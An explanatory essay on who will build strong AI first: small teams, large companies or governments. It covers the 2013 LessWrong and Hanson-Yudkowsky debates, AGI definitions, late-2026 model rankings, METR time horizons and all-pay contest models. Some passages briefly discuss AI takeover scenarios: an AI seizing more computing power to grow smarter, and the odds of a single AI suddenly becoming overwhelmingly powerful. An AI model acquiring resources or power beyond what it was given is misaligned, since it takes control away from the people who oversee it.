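# Will a Large, Well-Funded Organisation Such as Google or the US Department of Defense Build Strong AI First?

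## What the question asks and who leads today

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Older writing often calls it strong AI or human-level AI. For well over a decade, writers on the risks of AI have disagreed about who will build such a system first. Some expected a small group with the right idea, while others expected a rich technology company such as Google or a state body such as the US Department of Defense. The answer matters to them because the builder will make many of the early choices about how the system works, how carefully to test it and what to use it for.

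The philosopher John Searle used the term "strong AI" in 1980 for the claim that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind. In the question of who will build it first, the term refers only to what a machine can do, so a machine could qualify without having any inner life.

In autumn 2013 a contributor to LessWrong, a web forum that hosted much of the early debate on AI risk, asked in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* why Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), believed that an organisation as small as MIRI could beat Google or the Department of Defense to human-level AI. Yudkowsky seemed to think that size gave no advantage and might even hurt, since in his view the work needed a few exceptional researchers who were free to pursue speculative ideas. The contributor agreed that twice as many researchers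 rarely solve a problem twice as fast, but thought Yudkowsky badly underrated how much extra researchers help. They disagreed about what economists call returns to scale, which here means how much the chance or speed of success rises when a project gets more money, staff or compute (the processing power used to train and run AI models).

MIRI's own plans did not depend on the answer. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, replied under the post that he doubted MIRI would build most of a safe AI itself, and said it might have to try only if no larger, better-funded organisation would. The contributor, a MIRI donor, was unsure but thought that if people at Google or the Department of Defense were going to build strong AI, spreading concern about safety might do more good than funding MIRI's technical research.

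### How high to set the bar

Definitions of AGI differ in how much they demand, and the name of the winner can change with the definition.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Read literally, this demanding definition covers nursing and plumbing as well as desk work, and requires systems to do better than people rather than match them.

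In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, graded systems by how well they do on a wide range of non-physical tasks, rather than setting a single threshold for AGI. An "emerging" AGI equals or slightly beats an unskilled person, and a "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult. The next two grades require reaching the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the highest requires outperforming everyone. The paper puts the ChatGPT of 2023 in the "emerging" grade.

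People have since started using the term more loosely. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz noted in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). A "jagged" system is superb at some tasks but poor at others that people would find no harder.

If the "emerging" grade is enough, OpenAI has the best claim to have been first, because it released ChatGPT in November 2022. If a jagged AGI counts, and "almost" is good enough, Anthropic could claim the title for a model it released in November 2026. By the standard of OpenAI's charter, the public evidence points to no winner yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Epoch's staff do demanding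 research, so the result doesn't show how the models would do in more routine jobs, but it still counts against any claim that they outperform people at most paid work.

The "competent" grade is the most open to dispute. Mowshowitz reported that Fable 5.2 has solved two open problems in theoretical physics, which hardly any skilled adult could do. Yet when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Whether such a system matches the median skilled adult depends heavily on which tasks are averaged.

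The standard for strong AI also affects which kind of organisation looks most likely to build it first. A low standard favours organisations that started early, but a high one would take longer to meet, which favours those that can keep funding the work and gives a government more time to enter the race or intervene.

### Inventing, training, owning and controlling

Even with a fixed definition of strong AI, "building it first" can mean inventing the key idea, training the first system, owning it, or controlling its use, and the same organisation need not do all four.

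Suppose a university group publishes a new way for a neural network to learn from very few examples. A company of sixty people uses the method to train the first AGI. A large technology firm had bought that company two years earlier, so the firm owns the model. A month after the first tests, the defence ministry uses emergency powers to decide who may run the system and on what tasks. People who had bet on academia, a small team, a rich company or the state could each claim to have won, depending on whether building AGI first means having the idea, training the system, owning it or controlling it.

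The same confusion affects the history of older inventions. *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers*, a LessWrong post, repeats the philosopher Saul Kripke's claim that he often met people who thought Einstein invented the atom bomb. Einstein supplied some early theory, but the Manhattan Project, which involved more than 100,000 people, built the bomb, and the US government owned it and decided on its use. A milder case in AI is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017 and OpenAI used to build ChatGPT.

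Much of the argument about governments depends on the difference between owning and controlling. A government project is an effort that a state owns or directs. A company that takes public grants, sells to the army or obeys a regulator does not count as one. Nationalisation happens when a state takes ownership of a private company or project. Government control is a state's power to take at least half of the important decisions on developing and deploying a technology, whoever employs the builders. The ministry in the invented case has government control without having nationalised anything. A forecaster who says that "the government will get AGI first" could mean any of the three, and evidence for one may be weak evidence for another.

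### The candidates

People in the early debate named several kinds of contender. One commenter under the 2013 post listed China, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Google and the bank Goldman Sachs. Another LessWrong post, *I know when the Singularity will occur*, named Google as the favourite, with Microsoft and the NSA among its rivals. Together with MIRI and the Department of Defense, these contenders fall into three kinds, which are small groups, large established companies and government projects. Universities are a fourth kind, since much of the basic research in AI came from them.

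The fifth kind is the newer company that set out to build AGI, which hardly figured in the 2013 question but matters most today. DeepMind began this way in London in 2010, OpenAI followed in 2015, and former OpenAI staff started Anthropic in 2021. Each began as a small group, but Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI and Anthropic have become large organisations. Someone who predicted in 2013 that a small team would win and someone who predicted that a huge company would win might both cite OpenAI as proof. To score such predictions fairly, we have to decide when to measure the organisation's size. The natural choice is when it trains the system, because that is when money and staff could help.

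### Who leads in December 2026

Private companies, rather than universities or government projects, train all of the leading frontier models, which are the most capable general AI models at a given time. The strongest publicly available ones are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4.

The order among the three depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale for comparing models over time. "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026" (Epoch AI, November 2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, and within a week Epoch found OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that a few months earlier GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, with a record 170 in mathematics, but behind it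 in software engineering by 164 to 167. In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year, so a two-point lead amounts to roughly seven weeks of progress.

A second measure, the GDPx benchmark, gives slightly different results. The research firm SemiAnalysis built GDPx from 206 tasks in fields where it expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology, finance and law. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, though they thought it was bad at software engineering. They found Fable 5.2 clever but expensive, and described Google's Gemini 4 Neon as a big improvement that people still overrate. Anthropic and OpenAI seem level, with Google close behind.

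Chinese developers lead in open-weight models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. Their best models are some months behind the best closed ones. In December 2026, Amazon released an open-weight model called Ergo as an American alternative. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored higher than Ergo on two coding tests, according to "Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights" (The Rundown AI, December 2026).

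Public rankings also leave out models that companies haven't released. Axios (November 2026), in "Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release", reported that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than the ones they sell. A company could therefore train the first AGI some time before outsiders hear of it, and another company might release one first.

It is harder to measure how far the leaders have come than to rank them. The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs the model on the same tasks, fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time, and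 finds the time at which that chance is 50 percent. In March 2025 this 50 percent horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on a new and harder set of tasks, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon does not mean that a model can replace an employee for 27 hours, because the human times come from people new to the project, who work more slowly than someone who knows it well. The tasks are also tidy, with goals that a program can check, and METR has found that agents do worse on messier work. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the share of each task that a model completes. GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, always succeeded on around a third of the tasks near that length and always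 failed on another third.

METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the new figure of 27 hours is equally uncertain, the true value could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62.

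Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks such numbers are badly misleading about real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared them with data that OpenAI and Google published on AI use by their own staff. At 80 percent reliability, a projection from benchmark scores gave a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September 2026. OpenAI's internal estimate was about 12 minutes and Google's about 9 minutes, so the projection was 133 and 177 times as long. Part of the gap comes from comparing different models, but when Naam matched them the ratios were still 33 and 41. His figure is a projection, not a METR measurement, but his complaint agrees in direction with METR's own finding about messy tasks.

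This dispute matters more for judging how near AGI is than who is ahead, since every developer's models seem to struggle with messy work. But it also shows that the ranking is incomplete. Naam points out that Anthropic has not published internal data as detailed as OpenAI's, so outsiders cannot compare the leading firms on the work that a demanding definition of AGI would require. Horizons are also doubling every 3.6 months, so a developer three months behind has about half the leader's horizon, and a leader that pauses for that long can lose its whole advantage.

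## The case for a small team with the right idea

The leading AI developers in December 2026 are all large and rich, but in June 2011 Yudkowsky made a serious case that a small team would build strong AI first. He was debating Robin Hanson at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had earlier spent nine years as an AI researcher, and the two had been arguing about AI since 2008 on a blog they shared. MIRI published the exchange in a 2013 book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

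Their formal topic was whether the first to build self-improving machines would quickly control a much larger share of the world than the first farmers or industrialists did. The answer depends on how far one project can get ahead of the others, so they spent much of the debate discussing where such a machine would come from.

### A confusing problem rather than a laborious one

Yudkowsky described a scenario he called a "brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he borrowed. A team much like the AGI projects of the time finds a few deep insights, combines them with what other scientists have published, and builds an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. The team can stay small because it doesn't have to do all the science. Yudkowsky told the audience, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would release theirs.

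An audience member had asked earlier whether a government might pull ahead by keeping its discoveries secret. Yudkowsky replied that, as far as he could tell, nothing happens when governments try to develop AI, though he said this might change over the next few decades.

To explain why, Yudkowsky compared building a mind with building a star. We know why a star is hard to build. Someone would have to gather a vast amount of hydrogen in one place. Building a mind feels like an enormous job because we have no idea how to do it, but he argued that this feeling shows only that we are confused. Nobody knows how much work will remain once the confusion clears, and he suspected that the answer would turn out to be fairly simple.

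If confusion is the obstacle, a project needs people who can clear it up. Yudkowsky proposed finding bright enough researchers, bringing them together and letting them work on the real problem. He thought governments did the opposite, asking for a progress report within two years to justify the official who had approved the grant, and relying on senior figures who had often become senior "by having failed to build it for the longest period of time". He added that he had met smart senior people in AI too. He wasn't very afraid of the government because he didn't think money for more staff or computers would solve the problem.

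Yudkowsky also weakened this argument by conceding that when governments fund long-term research, "it works". Hanson cuts him off mid-sentence in the full transcript, but the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate* includes the end of the sentence. Yudkowsky's complaint was therefore about how governments manage research, and a government that paid good people and left them alone would meet his conditions. So would a rich company that protected its laboratory from the rest of the business.

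Pay is a simpler explanation for the weakness of governments. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that AI companies have so much more talent partly because they can pay much higher salaries (openparliament.ca). If pay is the main reason, rich companies have the advantage, and a small institute is no better placed than a ministry.

Hanson partly agreed with Yudkowsky about governments. He thought a country in a total war would be wise to keep secret any technology with strong military uses but few others. In other cases, he expected secrecy to backfire, because a country usually gains more from a technology that the whole world improves together.

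The comparison with a star suggests that we don't know how much labour a mind requires, but it doesn't show that little is required, because a problem can be both confusing and laborious. Yudkowsky needed separate evidence that a few insights would be enough. His rough guess, based on reading an encyclopedia of cognitive science and Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic reasoning, was that about ten insights the size of Pearl's were still missing. He said the number was definitely not one or a thousand, and probably not a hundred, but admitted that this was one of his more intuitive claims.

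His other evidence came from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have almost the same brain areas, and he thought the roughly five million years since their lines split was too short a time for evolution to add much complex machinery. Yet humans do science and chimpanzees don't, so a fairly small change in design seems to have made a huge difference. When the same point came up in 2013, a LessWrong commenter gave what I think is the best short answer, which is that nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee. Even if the step from chimpanzee to human is small, a project starting from nothing also has to take all the steps before it.

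### More time or more scientists

Yudkowsky returned to the value of extra researchers in section 3.4 of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a 2013 paper that the debate book reprints. He argued that, for science, "an extra decade seems much more valuable than adding warm bodies". The section is mainly about whether an AI could outdo the whole human scientific community, but the argument also bears on whether a small team could outdo a large one.

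Yudkowsky began with a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov played over the internet against a "World Team" of more than 50,000 people. Four young chess stars coordinated the team, and about 5,000 people voted on a typical move. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put so much effort into a game. Yudkowsky argued that 5,000 brains failed to beat one largely because people can share their thoughts only through slow speech and can't copy a skill from one head to another.

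The game is weaker evidence for small teams than it first seems. Yudkowsky says the World Team played far better than its best individual members, so having more people did help. The team was also a crowd of volunteers, whereas a company can choose its staff, divide up the work and try to hire people as exceptional as Kasparov.

For science as a whole, Yudkowsky relied on his broad impression that the world had changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, even though the number of scientists had grown enormously. He offered several explanations, which favour different kinds of organisation.

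The explanation most charitable to scientists is that problems get harder about as fast as fields add people. Yudkowsky thought Intel, the chip maker, worked roughly this way, hiring as many researchers as it needed to keep up its usual pace. He doubted that whole fields did, because nobody plans their growth, so steady progress would require a coincidence. A contributor replying to him in *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* suspected that Intel was fairly typical. If so, a small team would struggle, because harder problems take more people.

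Discoveries may also have to come in a certain order. Nobody could have invented the jet plane at the same time as the internal combustion engine, however many engineers were available. Where this order limits progress, a large organisation gains little from its extra staff. But they cost it only money, so starting early matters more than being small.

Yudkowsky's less flattering explanations do support the case for a small team. One is the physicist Max Planck's remark that new scientific truths win because their opponents eventually die, which would favour newcomers who have no elders to outwait. Another is what he called "the hero theory". He had noticed that a ten-person startup often seems about as innovative as a corporation of ten thousand, and he wondered whether any organisation has room for only one to five "heroes" who are allowed to be important. On this theory, others who could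 have been heroes see that the places are taken and stop trying. He admitted that the mechanism was not very plausible.

He also suspected that countries know how to produce people with doctorates but not scientists, who learn their craft from a few lineages of experts. If he was right, whoever recruits those experts would have an advantage, and a rich company can outbid a small institute for them.

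Yudkowsky warned that the sociology of science was not really his field. In comparing two 40-year periods, he also conflates falling returns over time with the effect of team size at a given moment. Gwern Branwen's essay *Long Stagnation* sets out the thesis that each extra dollar or trained scientist now yields less than it used to. That could happen simply because scientists have already made the easy discoveries. It wouldn't mean that a team of ten does as well as a team of a thousand working at the same time.

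For a small team to win on equal terms, the returns to adding researchers would have to be very poor, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that a project's speed is proportional to *N*ᵃ, where *N* is the number of equally good researchers and *a* measures how much adding researchers helps. If *a* is 1, a project with a hundred times the staff runs a hundred times as fast. If *a* is 0.5, it runs ten times as fast. Even if *a* is only 0.1, the larger project is still about 1.6 times as fast and would finish a job that takes the small team ten years in a little over six.

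To win, a small team therefore needs much better people, an idea that the larger project lacks, or a field where returns on extra resources are close to zero, not just poor. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky mentioned colleagues who believed that doubling the amount of science leaves progress flat or even reduces it, but he said he wouldn't know how to defend that view.

In the same paper, he wrote that he couldn't exclude "some large agency" developing AI on huge amounts of hardware from the start. He also thought a "moderately well-funded project" might be able to buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to the relevant problems, so the small team he had in mind wasn't necessarily poor.

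### The lone genius bias

The 2013 contributor suspected that Yudkowsky's view came partly from a "lone genius bias", a tendency to credit one brilliant person with the work of many. Fiction often has one clever character who handles all the science. Thomas Edison's reputation may be a real example of the bias. People remember him as a brilliant inventor, but on one reading his major innovation was Menlo Park, the industrial laboratory where many other people worked for him.

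The contributor's largest example was the Manhattan Project. Most of its huge workforce built and ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium for the bomb, after physicists had worked out that a bomb was probably possible. In Yudkowsky's terms this was a star-building problem, in which the labour is large and well understood. The project shows that such problems exist and that a state can solve one quickly, but not that AI is one of them. Still, it is a poor precedent for a basement team. When a reader of *[SEQ RERUN] A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson* cited the bombs of August 1945 as a case of one tool giving a decisive advantage, the reply was that the United States was not a "small team".

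The contributor also pointed out that scientists share Nobel Prizes far more often than they did in 1901, but people who share a prize have not always worked together. François Englert and Peter Higgs, who won the 2013 physics prize for predicting the Higgs boson, had published separately in 1964. Confirming the prediction took thousands of experimenters, who could not share the prize because it is limited to three people. The discovery supports both sides, because one or two people had the idea and a huge organisation tested it.

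The decline of the single-author paper also has several possible causes. The contributor conceded that some scientists may add names to papers to raise one another's citation counts, but noted that philosophers, who gain less from working together, haven't started doing the same. The comparison is reasonable, though philosophers may have different customs about credit. More importantly, a paper with six authors is still the work of a small group, so the decline of lone authors is weak evidence about whether a small team can beat an organisation of thousands.

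The main weakness of the reply is that Yudkowsky wanted to bring several bright researchers together, so evidence against lone geniuses only partly applies to his claim. If people do tend to overrate small groups, that is a reason to lower one's estimate of their chances, but it doesn't show by how much.

Opinion outside the AI debate was also divided. The psychologist Simonton (2013), in *Scientific genius is extinct*, conceded that a single new genius would prove him wrong. Scientific American's *Is the age of scientific genius over?* distinguished whether geniuses still exist from whether they can still make discoveries like Einstein's or Darwin's. A small AI team needs both to be true. The LessWrong essay *The Myth of the Myth of the Lone Genius* took the opposite side, calling the dismissal of lone geniuses itself a cliché.

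The answer may depend on the kind of problem. A commenter on the 2013 post expected extra researchers to help most where progress needs several separate insights, since each new person is another chance of having one. The commenter expected individual geniuses to do best where someone has to hold one large, complicated problem in mind. If so, Yudkowsky's estimate of ten missing insights counts against him, because a larger organisation would have more chances at each one.

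Another commenter said mathematics still depends heavily on lone geniuses. That exception looks weaker now. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* reports that in August 2026 OpenAI was telling officials in Washington that its Astra model had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science.

### Brute force against philosophy

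Muehlhauser, who ran the small institute whose chances were in dispute, gave one of the clearest arguments for its larger rivals in the comments. He suspected that the easiest path to AGI was to "throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem" and build a "Kludge AI", a clumsy assembly of parts that works without anyone fully understanding why. It might then start improving itself by accident.

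His model was evolution, which produced human intelligence from specialised modules, some very general learning methods and a great deal of computation, without any philosophical insight. He thought Larry Page, Google's co-founder, was already trying this. He didn't expect it to work then, but thought Google, China, the NSA or Goldman Sachs might well succeed with the computers and researchers of about 2048.

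Muehlhauser still thought a small group might build strong AI first. Excellent philosophical skill is very rare, and he thought companies and spy agencies weren't looking for it, partly because they didn't know what it looked like. MIRI and its allies might therefore gather a surprisingly large share of the best "mathematician-philosophers" and finish a safe design before anyone else finished a kludged-together AI. He had a strong reason to hope for this because he thought a kludge was very unlikely to share human values.

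Other commenters asked why MIRI should be better than IBM at spotting philosophical talent, and one complained that the institute had redefined a good philosopher as one "who does things our way". The plan also required philosophy to be the missing ingredient, and later events have counted against this. The frontier models of 2026 come from general learning methods and enormous computing power, which is close to Muehlhauser's kludge, though they arrived far sooner than he expected. His prediction of how AI would be developed has held up much better than his hope that a small team could get there first.

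### Hanson's many small improvements

Hanson doubted that any basement team could get far ahead, however gifted its members. He argued that most innovation comes from a few good ideas followed by many small improvements, and he saw no reason for intelligence to be different. He compared intelligence to the quality of New York, which comes from thousands of little things. Yudkowsky answered that intelligence is more like a car, a machine with a design and a function.

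If Hanson is right, isolation puts a team at a disadvantage. A programming language with many users improves faster than one with few, because more people can fix it. One team may have thirty insights that its rivals lack, but the rivals will have thirty of their own, and staff who change jobs spread these insights between teams. Yudkowsky replied that an organisation can keep secrets if it is willing to do what secrecy requires, and gave the NSA as an example.

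Hanson gave a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and Yudkowsky gave it more than 10 percent. Both estimates are for a sudden takeover, which is a much stronger claim than a small team finishing first.

Hanson has kept to this view. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in 2019, he described intelligence as a large collection of tools, most of them useful only for particular jobs. He noted that the speed and efficiency of locomotives rose mostly in small steps. He accepted that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was a large jump, but thought it was no larger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), he argued that sudden leaps, broadly useful techniques and powerful secrets that one project keeps for a long time are each rare, and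 that a technology combining all three is rarer still.

Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, offered a good reply to Hanson in a conversation with him. The foundation thought a few insights might let an AI learn very quickly how to improve in many areas. The finished system could then be as complicated as Hanson expects, even though its designers had found only a small set of learning methods.

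Today's language models partly fit that description, since a fairly compact training method produces a network with billions of learned numbers. But running the method takes a lot of computing power, so even if Yudkowsky is right that a few ideas are enough, a small team may not be able to afford to use them.

Hanson's record since 2011 is also mixed. In 2019 he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which now looks far too slow. He also expected ideas to spread and leads to stay small, and this has held up better, given how closely Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are matched. That is evidence against a small team building strong AI first, but it doesn't favour any particular large organisation.

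### Small firms now

Yudkowsky no longer presents a small team as the way to a good outcome. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, call for an international halt to developing superintelligence, whoever is building it.

Founders of new companies now make the more hopeful version of the argument. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in June 2024 to work on a single product, and within three months it had raised $1 billion with about ten employees. Axios reported in August 2026 that Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and several other top researchers were leaving to start Discovery Loop, which aims to automate machine learning research and apply the results first to its own AI designs. Richard Socher's Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars for similar work.

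Like Yudkowsky, these founders believe in a few exceptional people who are free to follow their own ideas, but they evidently don't share his view that money and computers matter little. Discovery Loop gets both backing and computing power from Google, the company its founders were leaving. People also leave startups for larger companies. Lilian Weng, for example, left Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she co-founded, to lead OpenAI's work on AI that improves itself.

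Automated research could still give a small team a chance, because a dozen people whose AI systems can do research well enough would no longer need thousands of human researchers. But to get ahead, they would need AI systems that are better at research than everyone else's. Anthropic and OpenAI currently have the strongest models, including some they haven't released, and can use them for their own research first.

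## The case for the richest technology companies

Even today's small AI companies rely on large ones for money and computers. Phil Goetz argued in about 2013 that this kind of wealth would probably decide who builds strong AI. His LessWrong post *I know when the Singularity will occur* is about the moment when an AI starts rewriting its own code and quickly surpasses human ability. "The race to win the Singularity is over," he wrote, "and Google has won."

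Goetz thought Google had more computing power than anyone else and the most experience in spreading work across many machines. He thought it also had the largest stores of online and personal data, the largest library of scanned books and the most people able and willing to work on AI. He said a rival started with a billion dollars would still be 15 years and $299 billion behind.

The title was a joke. Goetz supposed that the first AI would need all of Google's servers, so the company would run it between midnight and 5 a.m. in California, when the servers were least busy. A Google software engineer replied that the servers were already busy at night and that an AI team would have its own machines.

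Goetz later added a note: "Do I really believe all that? No." He still thought Google was more likely to win than any other candidate. One commenter compared this to a lottery with a thousand tickets, in which one person holds ten and everyone else holds one. The person with ten tickets is the most likely winner but has only a 1 percent chance. The commenter asked Goetz for his probability that Google would win, but Goetz called the question a digression and declined to give one.

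He wanted readers to think instead about how much money would go into the first human-level AI. He thought well-funded efforts had usually succeeded first in similarly ambitious projects of recent decades, such as landing on the Moon or sequencing the human genome. He wrote that a very clever person could have invented cheap sequencing in the 1990s and read the genome alone, but nobody did. He thought spending on the first AI might follow a power law, a pattern in which a few very large cases outweigh all the small ones. If so, large corporations would deserve more attention than lone hackers, however many hackers there were.

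Goetz thought the size of the first project would affect what happened next. An AI built on a desktop computer could become much smarter by taking control of a million times more computing power. One that already used all of Google's machines couldn't do this, so it would have to improve its own design, and for that it would need to be smarter than the people who had just built it. The Google engineer doubted that this made a large AI safer, since an AI with so much computing power might find a more efficient design sooner than human researchers would.

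His two examples are better evidence for rich projects in general than for rich companies, because the US government paid for the Moon landing and for most of the public genome project. Celera, the private company in the genome race, started in 1998 with a faster method and about a tenth of the public project's budget. The two sides announced their drafts together in 2000, although Celera had used the public project's data. Both efforts clearly needed money, but Celera nearly won the genome race with much less than its older competitor.

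OpenAI later provided a direct test of Goetz's remark about a billion dollars. Its backers pledged that sum in 2015, though they paid only a fraction of it, and seven years later OpenAI released ChatGPT. It did this without Google's private data. One of Goetz's critics had said that the internet offered almost unlimited data to anyone, and OpenAI trained GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, largely on a free public archive of web pages. The same critic thought that Google's computers would matter mainly after someone had found the right algorithm. That prediction has held up less well, because OpenAI needed enormous computing power to train its models and got it from another rich company.

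### How much money raises the chance

Whether Goetz was right to expect a large investment depends on returns to scale. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a thousand projects spend $1 million each and five spend $10 billion each, and that one of them will build AGI first. Suppose also that each project's chance of building it first is proportional to *s*ᵃ, where *s* is its spending and *a* measures how much spending helps.

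| Chance is proportional to | All five rich projects | Each rich project | Each small project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending (*a* = 1) | 98% | 20% | 0.002% |
| Square root of spending (*a* = 0.5) | 33% | 6.7% | 0.07% |
| Nothing to do with spending (*a* = 0) | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

In the middle case, Goetz and the commenter who brought up the lottery are both right. Each rich project is a hundred times as likely to win as each small one, but there are so many small projects that one of them wins two times in three. Together, the five rich projects become more likely to win than the small ones once *a* exceeds about 0.58.

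The answer also depends on how many of the thousand small projects are trying to build AGI. If only ten are, the five rich projects together have a 98 percent chance of building it first, even in the square-root case. The formula also errs in favour of small projects by giving each of them some chance. If training an AGI costs at least $1 billion, a project with $1 million has no chance, whatever the value of *a*.

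### A race in which the losers also pay

Small projects may also decide that the race isn't worth entering. In 2019 two economists analysed this decision as an all-pay contest, in which every competitor pays to take part and the losers don't get their money back.

The players are companies or laboratories, and each chooses how much effort to put into research. The winner's prize is worth 1 and everyone else gets nothing. With two teams, team 1's chance of winning is

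*a*₁*x*₁ / (*b*₁ + *x*₁ + *x*₂)

where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two teams' efforts, *a*₁ is the best chance that team 1's ideas and technology could ever give it, and *b*₁ measures how hard it finds the research. (This *a* is not the one in the table.) Each unit of effort costs the team *c*₁, so its expected profit is its chance of winning minus *c*₁*x*₁. Team 2 has the same formulas with its own numbers. Each team tries to make its chance of winning as high as possible without expecting to lose money.

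A team therefore adds effort until its expected profit falls to zero. For team 1, this happens when *x*₁ + *x*₂ = *a*₁/*c*₁ − *b*₁. The right-hand side is the team's "competition coefficient", the combined effort at which it breaks even. If team 1 has the higher coefficient, it can keep adding effort past the point where team 2 would start to lose money. In equilibrium, where neither team would gain by changing its choice alone, team 1 puts in all the effort and team 2 stays out. Two teams with equal coefficients can divide the effort in any way. With more than two teams, only those with the highest coefficient enter.

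Suppose that AGI is worth $100 billion. Both teams have *a* = 0.4 and *b* = 0.1, but a unit of effort costs 1 for team 1 and 1.6 for team 2, perhaps because team 1 makes its own chips. Their coefficients are 0.3 and 0.15. Team 1 spends $30 billion for a 30 percent chance of winning, so on average it breaks even. Team 2 spends nothing because, given team 1's effort, it would expect to lose money on every dollar it spent.

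The economists then added an intermediate prize for an advanced system that falls short of AGI, which in practice could be the income from selling chatbots and coding tools. Suppose this prize is worth half as much as AGI, and a team's chance of winning it is at most 60 percent. Team 1 now spends $60 billion instead of $30 billion. Its chance of AGI rises only from 30 to 34 percent, but it also has a 51 percent chance of the smaller prize. Team 2 still stays out. But with different numbers, the smaller prize could change who enters, because a team that is good at making products might overtake one with a better chance of reaching AGI.

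The teams' goals matter too. If team 1, the stronger team, wants the highest profit and has no rival, it spends only $10 billion, even without an intermediate prize. That gives team 2 a reason to enter if it still cares only about winning. In the new equilibrium, each team spends about $9 billion, and team 2 has a 9 percent chance of building AGI, compared with 15 percent for team 1. This is closer to what happened between Google and OpenAI than the basic version, in which the weaker team never enters.

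The model favours the strongest team, which need not be the richest, because a team's competition coefficient doesn't include its wealth. If a better idea raises team 2's *a* from 0.4 to 0.7, its coefficient rises to about 0.34, and it drives team 1 out of the race despite having higher costs. But team 2 has to spend $54 billion to do so. The model assumes that a team with good enough prospects can find the money, so it doesn't show whether anyone would lend that much to a small team.

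In 2019 the economists thought about half a dozen teams could seriously compete for AGI. They noted that Amazon, IBM and Google dominated American patent applications in machine learning. Their number was about right, but of those three companies only Google now trains one of the leading models.

### Why Google was late

IBM and Amazon show that a rich company can fall behind in a field where it once looked strong. A commenter under *I know when the Singularity will occur* pointed out that people once thought IBM had won, and later thought Microsoft had. Goetz replied that neither company had ever acted as if its goal was to develop AI, whereas Google had.

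The business scholar Clayton Christensen gave a well-known explanation of why established companies lose such contests, the innovator's dilemma. A new product is often too crude at first to be much use to a company's best customers, so the company sensibly concentrates on what those customers want. By the time the new product is good enough for them, a newer company leads the market.

The economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier pointed to a simpler problem, which is that a new product can replace profits the company already makes. Suppose a chatbot would earn $20 billion a year but take $15 billion from a search company's advertising. The search company would gain only $5 billion by launching it, while a newcomer would gain all $20 billion. Once the newcomer launches, the search company will lose much of its advertising income whatever it does, so it has far more reason to offer its own chatbot.

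Google's behaviour fits this pattern fairly well. Its researchers published the transformer in 2017. In 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a chatbot built on that design, but didn't release it to the public. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, left that year after Google declined to release a chatbot he had worked on. Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Google's managers declared a "code red".

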